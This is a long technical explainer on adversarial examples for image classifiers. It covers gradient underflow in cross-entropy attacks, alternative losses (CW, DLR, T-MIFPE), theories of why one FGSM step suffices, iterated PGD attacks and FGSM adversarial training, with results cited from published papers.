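Rounding near 1 causes the earlier failure. Standard software computes the correct class's entry as $p_y-1$, which becomes zero if $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses $2^{-10}$ as the limit of rounding error for 16-bit numbers and $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers. With one dominant rival and a logit gap of $\Delta$, $1-p_y$ is about $e^{-\Delta}$, so it reaches the 16-bit limit at a gap of $10\ln2\approx6.9$ and the 32-bit limit at $23\ln2\approx15.9$.

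The gradient doesn't vanish at these gaps, because its entries for the wrong classes are still nonzero. But it loses the term that lowers the correct class, and some signs can flip. For example, a cat image might have logits of 14 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox in 16-bit arithmetic. If brightening a pixel raises the cat logit by 3 and the dog logit by 1 without affecting fox, the attack should darken that pixel. But cat's gradient entry rounds to zero, leaving only dog's small positive entry, so the attack brightens the pixel and makes the model more certain of "cat".

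At larger gaps, the other classes' probabilities underflow, meaning they are too small to store and become zero. The smallest positive number is $2^{-24}$ in 16-bit arithmetic and $2^{-149}$ in 32-bit arithmetic, and $e^{-\Delta}$ reaches these values at gaps of 16.6 and 103.3.

| Number format | Gap at which the correct class's entry can round to zero | Gap at which a rival's probability underflows |
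|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 6.9 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 15.9 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | 36.0 | 744.4 |

When every entry of the input gradient is zero, its sign is zero too, and FGSM returns the original image. The test program then records a correct classification "under attack". The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish this from real robustness, so it is worth counting the entries that are exactly zero before trusting a good result.

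The gaps in the table are approximate. Rounding to the nearest number instead of truncating adds about 0.7 to each. Some hardware settings replace the very smallest numbers with zero, which lowers the 32-bit underflow gap to about 87 and the 16-bit one to about 10. Underflow can also happen in earlier layers, where the backward pass multiplies small gradient entries by small weights. Multiplying the loss by a large positive constant before the backward pass reduces this underflow without changing the gradient's signs, but it can't restore a probability that has already become zero.

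### Models that looked robust because of their logits

Multiplying a classifier's logits by a positive constant doesn't change its predictions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that this alone can push $p_y$ to 1 and disable an attack on the cross-entropy loss. They also showed that dividing the logits can make such an attack work again, using an existing CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran the same attack on 1,000 test images each time, with 100 gradient-sign steps and a budget of 0.031. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect.

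In their main evaluation, the model classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, which would have made it one of the most robust CIFAR-10 models of its time. An attack on a loss that doesn't saturate reduced it to 41.16%. The model's developers had reported 43.17%, so the published figure was roughly right in this case, but an outside tester using the standard attack would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

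These were iterated attacks, but a zero gradient affects a single step in the same way. Gupta and Ajanthan write both FGSM and PGD using the sign of the loss gradient at the current image. If that sign is zero at the starting image, the first step leaves the image unchanged, and every later step computes the same zero gradient. If anything, an iterated attack has a better chance than FGSM, because it often starts from a random point where some of the gradient may be nonzero. Dividing the logits would restore the direction of an FGSM step on this model, but one step is unlikely to bring the accuracy down to 41%.

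Large logits can come from a defence. Carlini and Wagner examined defensive distillation, which divides the logits by a constant $T$ during training but not afterwards, so the finished network's logits are about $T$ times as large. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which used a different objective, succeeded on every image.

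Cross-entropy attacks can also fail because of a design choice that had nothing to do with security. Gupta and Ajanthan studied networks whose weights are restricted to $-1$ or $+1$ to save memory and computing time. Under a 20-step attack with a perturbation limit of 8 levels out of 255, an ordinary 18-layer network had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while one with binary weights had 26.98%. Another architecture, with both weights and activations restricted, had 78.01%. Gupta and Ajanthan then multiplied the logits by a constant chosen to keep the correct class's probability a fixed distance below 1 and the Jacobian at a moderate scale. After this change, the attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

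### Rescaling also changes the weights of the rivals

Dividing the logits rescues a gradient that has underflowed, but it has another effect even when the arithmetic is fine. If we multiply all the logits by $c$, the ratio between two rivals' weights becomes

$$\frac{w_j}{w_k}=e^{\,c\,(Z_j-Z_k)}$$

A large $c$ puts nearly all the weight on the wrong class with the largest logit, while a small $c$ spreads it almost evenly over all the wrong classes, even unlikely ones. In the two-pixel example, multiplying the logits by more than about 1.2 gives dog enough weight to flip the sign of the gradient at the second pixel, so FGSM succeeds.

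Logits that are too close together can also weaken an attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) tested GAIRAT, a defence that gives more weight in training to images near the boundary between classes. Its reported accuracy under a 20-step attack on CIFAR-10 was 53.76%. Multiplying its logits by 10 during the attack reduced that to 43.89%. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger gradients, but the shift of weight towards the strongest rival class seems more likely to be the main reason, since a gradient-sign step ignores the gradient's length.

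The same multiplication made the attack weaker on two other models. A model with ordinary adversarial training (training on attacked images) went from 46.73% to 52.61%, and one trained on milder adversarial examples went from 46.79% to 68.63%. This is roughly what one would expect, because a factor of 10 turns any gap above 1.6 into one above 16, where 32-bit rounding starts to remove the correct class's entry. No single constant is right for all models, so Hitaj and colleagues searched values between 0.01 and 100 for each one.

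*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) reports both problems in a comparison of 19 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks. The models on which cross-entropy attacks performed worst were either unusually confident or unusually unsure. One of the unsure models had logits close to zero and never gave any class a probability above 0.51. A cross-entropy attack left its accuracy at 52.34%. Dividing the logits for each image by the largest absolute logit and multiplying them by 10 lowered its accuracy under attack to 18.29%.

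Rescaling affects only how the attacker computes the perturbation. The tester should still classify the perturbed image with the original model, although rescaling by a positive constant wouldn't change the predicted class.

### Losses that avoid the softmax

The simplest replacement is the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, often called the CW loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}}=\max_{k\ne y}Z_k-Z_y$$

The margin loss, which is the strongest rival's logit minus the correct class's logit, is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $-1$ for the correct class, $+1$ for the strongest rival and zero for the rest, whatever the model's confidence. This gradient contains no exponentials that could underflow. In the two-pixel example, the attack with this loss raises both pixels and succeeds. However, the loss ignores every rival but the one with the highest logit,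 and a smaller change to the pixels might reach a different class.

Croce and Hein object that the CW loss still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle cause numerical trouble again. Their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by another difference between logits. If $Z_{(1)}\ge Z_{(2)}\ge Z_{(3)}$ are the three highest logits,

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}=-\frac{Z_y-\max_{k\neq y}Z_k}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

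Adding a constant to all the logits or multiplying them by a positive one leaves this ratio unchanged. For a correctly classified image, it lies between $-1$ and 0, reaching 0 when the strongest rival's logit equals that of the correct class. The denominator also affects the direction of the step. For the logits 4, 2 and 1, the gradient is $(-0.111,\,0.333,\,-0.222)$, so the attack lowers the fox logit as well as raising the dog logit. This helps to single out one rival, but uses some of the budget to lower a class that wasn't the top prediction. The DLR is undefined for two classes, though the plain margin then gives the same gradient signs as cross-entropy.

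There is a targeted version for a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}^{t}=-\frac{Z_y-Z_t}{Z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(Z_{(3)}+Z_{(4)})}$$

The attacker maximises the targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, whereas a targeted cross-entropy step lowers the loss for the target class $t$. Croce and Hein ran this attack against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it beat the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models, in one case by 12.48 percentage points. A tester using a one-step attack can do the same, but needs nine backward passes instead of one.

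Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy and choose the scale separately for each image:

$$L=-\log p_y^{(c)},\qquad c=\frac{t}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(2)}}$$

Here $p_y^{(c)}$ is the probability of the correct class after multiplying the logits by $c$. The backward pass has to treat $c$ as a constant, although it depends on the logits. The earlier version, MIFPE (2023), fixed $t$ at 1. The new one, T-MIFPE, uses the $t$ that maximizes $c\,(1-p_y^{(c)})$ while the model still classifies the input correctly. This quantity multiplies the gradient of the margin between the top two classes, so a large value keeps that part of the gradient well above the rounding error.

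For the logits 4, 2 and 1, the best $t$ is about 1.23, which means multiplying the logits by 0.62. The four losses then compare as follows:

| Loss | Cat (correct) | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.156 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| CW margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.111 | 0.333 | −0.222 |
| Rescaled cross-entropy (T-MIFPE) | −0.191 | 0.124 | 0.067 |

T-MIFPE gives fox only 35% of the weight, up from 27%, so it still fails on the two-pixel image, as plain cross-entropy does. The CW and DLR steps both succeed. A loss that gives weight to every class is less likely to miss an easy one, but its step is more likely to be a compromise between several classes.

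### What the comparisons found

All the published figures here come from 100-step attacks and measure accuracy under attack, so lower means a stronger attack. Croce and Hein compared three losses on 43 models with L-infinity budgets. The average accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss. Rare but severe failures are not visible in these averages. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0% with the targeted DLR loss. Across all their models, the targeted DLR loss was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, whereas cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind. The CW loss did up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better.

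On models without such problems, the ranking of the losses is much less clear. In Schwinn and colleagues' comparison, the CW loss was best on 12 of the 19 models, cross-entropy on 4 and the DLR on 3. Cross-entropy also did best on all nine models with random components that Croce and Hein tested. It keeps lowering the model's confidence after the prediction has changed, which helps when the prediction varies from one run to the next.

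Yu and colleagues report that Atzmon and colleagues' model was 79.12% accurate under attack with cross-entropy, but only 40.12% accurate with T-MIFPE. The CW loss did equally well, at 40.07%. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, T-MIFPE brought accuracy 0.6 to 3.2 points lower than cross-entropy did, and on MNIST the difference was at most 0.3 points. T-MIFPE improved on the older MIFPE by less than 0.2 points on those CIFAR-10 models and did very slightly worse on two ImageNet models. Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

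Yu and colleagues take the consistent advantage over cross-entropy as evidence that floating-point error is what limits cross-entropy. This is convincing for models with huge logits, but less so for the rest. Most of the robust models that Schwinn and colleagues examined had an average confidence of about 67%, and at that level 32-bit rounding errors are tiny compared with the gradient. Rescaling also redistributes the weight among the rival classes, which may well explain most of the 2 or 3 points. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help settle the question, because any gain from precision should appear there too.

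No choice of loss helps if the network's own derivatives are uninformative. One defence in Croce and Hein's evaluation made the classifier's output jump as the image changed. Attacks using cross-entropy left its accuracy at 39.99% and those using the targeted DLR loss left it at 32.34%, but an attack that uses no gradients reduced it to 20.44%. Training can also produce misleading gradients, even when the logits are of ordinary size.

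For a one-step test, it makes sense to try several losses. They can share one forward pass, so each adds only a backward pass and a classification of the perturbed image. Croce and Hein count an image as broken if any attack in their collection changes the prediction, and the same rule works for single steps with cross-entropy, the CW margin and the DLR.

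## Why a single step is often enough

A one-step attack works only if a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, lies close to the image and the gradient at the image stays roughly accurate over the whole step. Goodfellow and colleagues used the linearity of neural networks to explain both why adversarial examples exist (the first condition) and why such a simple method finds them (the second). Later work largely supports their explanation of why the method succeeds, but linearity alone doesn't explain why adversarial examples exist.

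### The case for linearity

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in extremely rare pockets scattered everywhere among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. They suspected that the strong non-linearity of deep networks created these pockets. If so, FGSM should rarely work, because a straight step of fixed length would usually miss them.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers choose ReLU and maxout units because nearly linear functions are easy to train. Sigmoid units flatten at both ends, so engineers tune them to stay mostly in the nearly straight middle. Small changes to many pixels then add up, as in the dimension argument above.

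"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives its most direct evidence in a plot for one MNIST image of a 4. The plot shows how all ten logits of a maxout network change with $\epsilon$ as the image moves along its gradient-sign direction. The logits followed nearly straight line segments, and the wrong predictions stayed the same over wide ranges of $\epsilon$. An attacker therefore only has to go far enough in roughly the right direction. But the plot covers a single image and a single network, and it gives little evidence about other directions.

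The RBF network from the 2014 results, by contrast, had an average confidence of 60.6% on clean images but only 1.2% on the FGSM examples it got wrong. (Each class has its own output, so the confidences don't have to add up to 1.) Goodfellow and colleagues also tested several models on 10,000 images of pure noise, counting an error whenever a model assigned any digit a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35% for a maxout network, 59.8% for a linear softmax classifier and zero for the RBF network. This fits the linear account, because a linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, while an RBF unit's response falls toward zero.

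The comparison is less convincing because the RBF network is a worse classifier than the others. RBF networks generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with quadratic units, every one that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data. They therefore lacked the accurate, strongly non-linear network that a fair test would need.

### Transfer between models

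The linear account also offers a simple explanation of why perturbations transfer between networks. A perturbation computed on one network raises another network's loss if the perturbation has a positive dot product with the second network's loss gradient, so the two networks' gradients need only be roughly similar. In the ensemble of twelve maxout networks, perturbations aimed at one member were nearly as effective as those aimed at all twelve, with error rates of 87.9% and 91.1% respectively.

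Different networks that misclassify the same adversarial example also tend to choose the same wrong class, which randomly placed pockets of adversarial examples wouldn't explain. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that these networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. To test this, they attacked a deep maxout network on MNIST and gave the images it misclassified to two shallow models.

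| Shallow model | Chose the maxout network's wrong class | Chose it when both models were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The second column is the better measure of agreement because the first also depends on how often each shallow model makes mistakes. Dividing the first column by the second shows that softmax regression was wrong on about 65% of these images and the RBF network on about 29%. Guessing at random among the nine wrong digits would give about 11% in the second column.

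The 30-point gap between the two models supports the linear hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the RBF network's 54.3% to a linear component in its behaviour, since the network also matched softmax regression's class 53.6% of the time. The agreement could also arise because some digits look alike. A slightly damaged 4 is closer to a 9 than to a 0, and any reasonable classifier will tend to confuse the same pairs. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer.

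### What the theorems prove

For networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved that one gradient step is enough. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}a_\ell\,\psi(w_\ell^\top x)$$

Here $\psi$ is the activation function, $k$ is the number of hidden units, the weight vectors $w_\ell$ are random with length about 1, and each $a_\ell$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class. The input has $d$ values and is scaled to length $\sqrt d$, so a typical value is about 1 in size.

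The proof has three parts, each true with high probability:

1. The output $|f(x)|$ is of order 1, because the random terms mostly cancel.
2. The gradient also has a length of order 1.
3. The gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than $\sqrt d$.

If a function has a value of about 1 and a steady downward slope of about 1, a step of length about 1 brings it to zero. The input has length $\sqrt d$, so the step is shorter than the input by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the step is roughly 0.26% of the input's length, ignoring the constants in the theorem.

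A single step is enough when the gradient changes little along it. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the relative error in the predicted change of $f$ is at most the relative change in the gradient over the step. Suppose $f(x)=1$ and the attacker chooses a step that should lower it by 2, to $-1$. If the gradient changes by no more than 10% of its length within that distance, $f$ ends up between $-1.2$ and $-0.8$, and the prediction flips.

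For smooth activations, the gradient is stable because the second derivatives are small, of order $1/\sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors. A ReLU has no second derivative at its bend, so the proof instead counts the units that switch on or off. A step of length 1 in a typical direction changes a unit's input by only about $1/\sqrt d$, so only units with inputs very close to zero can switch. For the 224-by-224 image, that is about one unit in a thousand. The gradient isn't a typical direction because it depends on the same weights, so most of the proof bounds the change for all directions at once.

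Two later papers removed many of the restrictions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to deeper networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) needed approximate linearity only along the gradient, so it could drop the upper limit on width.

| Result | Depth | Activation | Width |
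|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers | Smooth or ReLU | Less than exponential in $d$; for ReLU, also somewhat larger than $d$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number of layers | ReLU | The narrowest layer must exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest |
| Montanari and Wu | Two or more layers | Almost any continuous function | No upper limit |

In Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, however, the constant in the perturbation size grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also show that a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of $d$ computes a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

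These theorems are about steps along the gradient, measured by L2 length, but FGSM steps along the gradient's sign. For random two-layer networks this probably makes little difference. Montanari and Wu show that the gradient's entries behave almost like independent Gaussian numbers. For such a gradient, a signed step changes the linear approximation about 80% as much as a gradient step of the same L2 length. Since Bubeck and colleagues' bound on how much the gradient changes holds in every direction, a signed step about 25% longer should also work.

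The random weights are a more serious limitation, because networks are trained before they are deployed. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that certain trained two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable, but it requires the number of training examples to be at most about $\sqrt d$. For MNIST that is about 28 examples, while the actual training set has 60,000. A single step also fails on some trained networks where several steps succeed, so no theorem can guarantee that a single step works on all networks.

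Montanari and Wu also discuss an argument based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and each of two classes covers a fixed share of it, almost every input lies close to the boundary between them, however crooked that boundary is. This argument can explain why adversarial examples exist, but not why following the gradient should lead to one.

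### Linear models without adversarial examples

A classifier can be linear and still have no adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) demonstrated this with images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, on 5,000 images from each class. It ignored the left half and gave every pixel on the right nearly the same weight. Moving an image to the boundary therefore means turning its right half grey, which changes each of those pixels by about 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. A person would also place that grey image between the two classes.

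Tanay and Griffin also object to the dimension argument. The shift $w^\top\delta$ grows with the number of pixels, but the score $w^\top x$ can grow just as fast, leaving their ratio unchanged. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. To make the classifier mislabel 99% of the digits, the perturbation needed an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both equal about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many pixels.

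This seems to contradict the theorems, but the two results make different assumptions about the weights. For a linear score without a constant term, the L2 distance to the boundary as a fraction of the input's length is

$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_2\,\|x\|_2}$$

which is the absolute cosine of the angle between the weights and the image. Random weights are nearly perpendicular to any given image, so this fraction is about $1/\sqrt d$. Enlarging a digit smoothly enlarges the pattern of weights with it and keeps the angle the same. High dimension therefore makes adversarial examples possible, but whether a trained model has them depends on how its weights line up with the data.

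Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary tilts. Training images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction of low variance brings it much closer to the images without changing many of their labels. In one of their examples, the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and the boundary's angle changes from 9 to 81 degrees. Only 0.2% of the points change class, but a point 1 unit along the first direction is now 0.16 from the boundary instead of 0.99.

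They also found that the strength of regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model simple, controls how much a linear classifier's boundary tilts. A very strong penalty places the boundary midway between the average images of the two classes, while a penalty that is too weak lets it tilt to fit chance patterns in the training data.

Boundary tilting and linearity offer competing explanations of why adversarial examples exist, but both are consistent with a single step being enough. A flat boundary is still flat when tilted, so one gradient step reaches it, and adversarial examples fill the whole region beyond it instead of small pockets. Boundary tilting has more trouble explaining why adversarial examples made for one network also fool others. If a network tilts its boundary to fit accidents in its own training images, a network trained on other images should tilt differently. Transfer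 would make sense if the directions in which images vary little contained real information about the classes, because different networks would then tend to learn the same ones.

The mathematics also covers only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt in deep networks. The loss gradient would then stay closer to the directions in which real images vary, which might be why it looks more meaningful to people.

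### Patterns that people don't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) present experiments suggesting that adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes. They call a pattern a non-robust feature if it helps predict the label on ordinary images but a small perturbation can reverse it. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use such patterns because its training loss does not favour patterns that people can see.

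To test this, they altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it a different class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog, for instance, might be perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat". They trained new networks only on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
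|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed new label for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats. Yet the CIFAR-10 networks reached 43.7% accuracy, when guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the new class.

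Networks trained on similar data can learn the same patterns, which is a good explanation for why adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result would be hard to explain if the perturbations only exploited quirks of one network.

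Features of this kind can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, because the random networks in the theorems are vulnerable despite having learned nothing from data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge other causes and describe work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

Their account also does not explain why one step is enough. They define a feature as any function of the pixels, which includes functions whose gradients change direction constantly, and FGSM would work poorly against a network built on such features. Montanari and Wu point out that non-robust features are compatible with approximate linearity. The two ideas fit together well if the data determine which directions are sensitive and the network is close enough to linear for a single gradient to reveal them.

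### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. Researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If thirty features each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target feature, activating all thirty with strength 1 adds 3 to the target's measured activation. Ordinary images rarely activate so many of these features at once, but an attacker can alter an image so that it does.

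In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition explains adversarial examples, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable to a one-step L2 attack, though vulnerability dipped at one arrangement of the features. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition.

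Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used linear networks that add up evidence for several classes and pick the class with the largest total. A formula gives the correct class for any input, so they could check that a perturbation hadn't changed it. Attacks succeeded when the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes. When it had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, although the network was just as linear. Like Tanay and Griffin's half-black images, this shows that linearity isn't sufficient for adversarial examples.

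The perturbations from an iterated attack also closely match the ones the superposition theory predicts, with reported cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gradient of the difference between two logits is the same at every input in a linear network. An effective attack should therefore find that direction whether or not superposition is the reason it works.

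Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and varied how strongly the input features occurred together. When the features were independent, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the features were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. With a correlation pattern across all the classes, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% transferred. These results show one way that training on the same data can give different networks the same weaknesses.

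Evidence from realistic networks is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and measured how attacks affected the logits of classes other than the original and the target. When this layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

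Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, though they acknowledge that nobody can yet vary it directly in a realistic network. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activations into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, as one would expect if the robust networks had less superposition. But a network that had stopped using non-robust features would also have fewer features to reconstruct, so the result fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation as well.

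Gorton and Lewis's count of active features also raises doubts about how much superposition explains the success of a single step. In the last stage of an ordinary-sized ImageNet network, clean images activated 126 features on average, FGSM images 128 and images from an iterated attack 351. The iterated attack may well exploit many overlapping features deep in the network. FGSM increased the count noticeably only in earlier layers, from 36 to 46 in the first. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference between the attacks to iterated attacks being stronger, but without success rates for both, the counts can't show whether FGSM fooled the network in some other way or fooled it less often.

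## Checking a one-step result and training on one-step attacks

If an FGSM step turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, the model has an adversarial example within the budget. Anyone can verify the example, however it was found, by classifying the image again and measuring the change. A failed step rules out only one of the many images the budget allows. Accuracy under the worst perturbation within the budget therefore can't be higher than accuracy under FGSM, and may be far lower.

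On ImageNet, FGSM can cause far fewer errors than attacks that take many small steps. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 network on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16 levels out of 255 per pixel. The error rate was 65% under FGSM, 78% with many small steps on the same loss, and practically 100% with small steps towards the least likely class. Nearly all the images that the network still classified correctly under FGSM therefore had an adversarial example within the budget.

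### When the full step goes too far

FGSM measures the slope of the loss once, at the original image, and then spends the whole budget. If the loss bends downwards on the way, the step can jump over the region where the model fails. Let $t$ be the fraction of the budget used along the signed direction, and suppose that the loss changes by

$$J(t)=4t(0.9-t)$$

The slope at $t=0$ is 3.6, so the linear approximation predicts that the full step will raise the loss by 3.6. But $J(1)=-0.4$, so the attack lowers the loss and makes the model more confident in the right answer. Stopping at $t=0.45$ raises the loss by 0.81, the most possible in this direction. If the prediction changes once the loss has risen by 0.5, any step between about 0.17 and 0.73 of the budget succeeds, and the full step fails.

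One precaution is to try several step lengths up to the limit and count the attack on an image as successful if any of them works. They all use the same gradient, so each extra length needs only one more forward pass. Plotting accuracy against the perturbation limit also helps, because a rise in the curve, like the one between 8 and 16 levels in the earlier ImageNet results, means that the test is missing adversarial examples. But these checks only search along one line, so they can miss failures in other directions.

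### The iterated attack

An iterated attack recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it can change direction. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose a budget $\epsilon$, a smaller step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $K$.
2. Add a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every input value, and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
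4. Add $\alpha$ times the sign of the gradient.
5. Project the image back into the budget by moving any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original to the nearest allowed value.
6. Clip to the valid range again.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there have been $K$ of them, and classify the result.
8. Repeat everything from other random starts, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds.

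In symbols, with $\Pi$ standing for the projection and the clipping,

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

Without the random start, a pixel with an original value of 120, a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 2 reaches 128 after four upward steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the projection moves it back to 128. The pixel can come down again if the gradient later changes sign. On the curve above, steps of 0.1 climb to $t=0.4$ and then alternate between 0.4 and 0.5. At both points, the loss is 0.80 above its starting value, close to the maximum of 0.81.

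Kurakin and colleagues introduced the version without a random start, the basic iterative method (BIM), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They changed each pixel by one level per step and took the smaller of $\epsilon+4$ and $1.25\epsilon$ steps, which is 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16, enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the budget. The version with random starts is projected gradient descent (PGD), from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains that BIM is essentially the same procedure as PGD, but that PGD explores more of the budget by restarting from many points. A test report should give the step size, the number of steps and the number of starts, because "PGD" alone could mean a very weak attack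 or a very strong one.

FGSM needs one gradient per image. An iterated attack with $K$ steps needs $K$ gradients per start, so 50 steps from 10 starts need 500. That is usually practical for a test, which runs once, but much less so for training, where the attack has to run on every batch. Training with FGSM takes two forward and backward passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights, while training with a 10-step attack takes eleven. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports using 53 workers, each with its own graphics card, to train an ImageNet network on PGD examples.

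FGSM has an advantage when the attacker can't compute the target's gradients. Kurakin and colleagues took images that had fooled one Inception v3 network and gave them to a second one trained from a different random initialisation. The second network misclassified 56% of the FGSM images, 46% of the BIM images and only 13% of those from the iterated attack on the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks overfit to one network's weights. Running both one-step and iterated attacks is therefore worthwhile in transfer tests.

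### Training on FGSM examples

Adversarial training mixes attacked images into the training data and keeps their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the clean and the attacked version of each image:

$$\tfrac12 L(x,y)+\tfrac12 L\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\,y\big)$$

The training program computes new perturbations for every batch, using the current weights. It treats each perturbation as a constant when it updates the weights, because the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

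For logistic regression we can write down exactly what this does. With labels $y=\pm1$ and a logit of $z=w^\top x+b$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-yz})$, and the FGSM step lowers $yz$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, as shown earlier. The loss on the attacked image is therefore

$$\log\Big(1+e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1-y(w^\top x+b)}\Big)$$

The formula printed in the 2014 paper multiplies the penalty by $y$ as well, which is correct only for $y=+1$.

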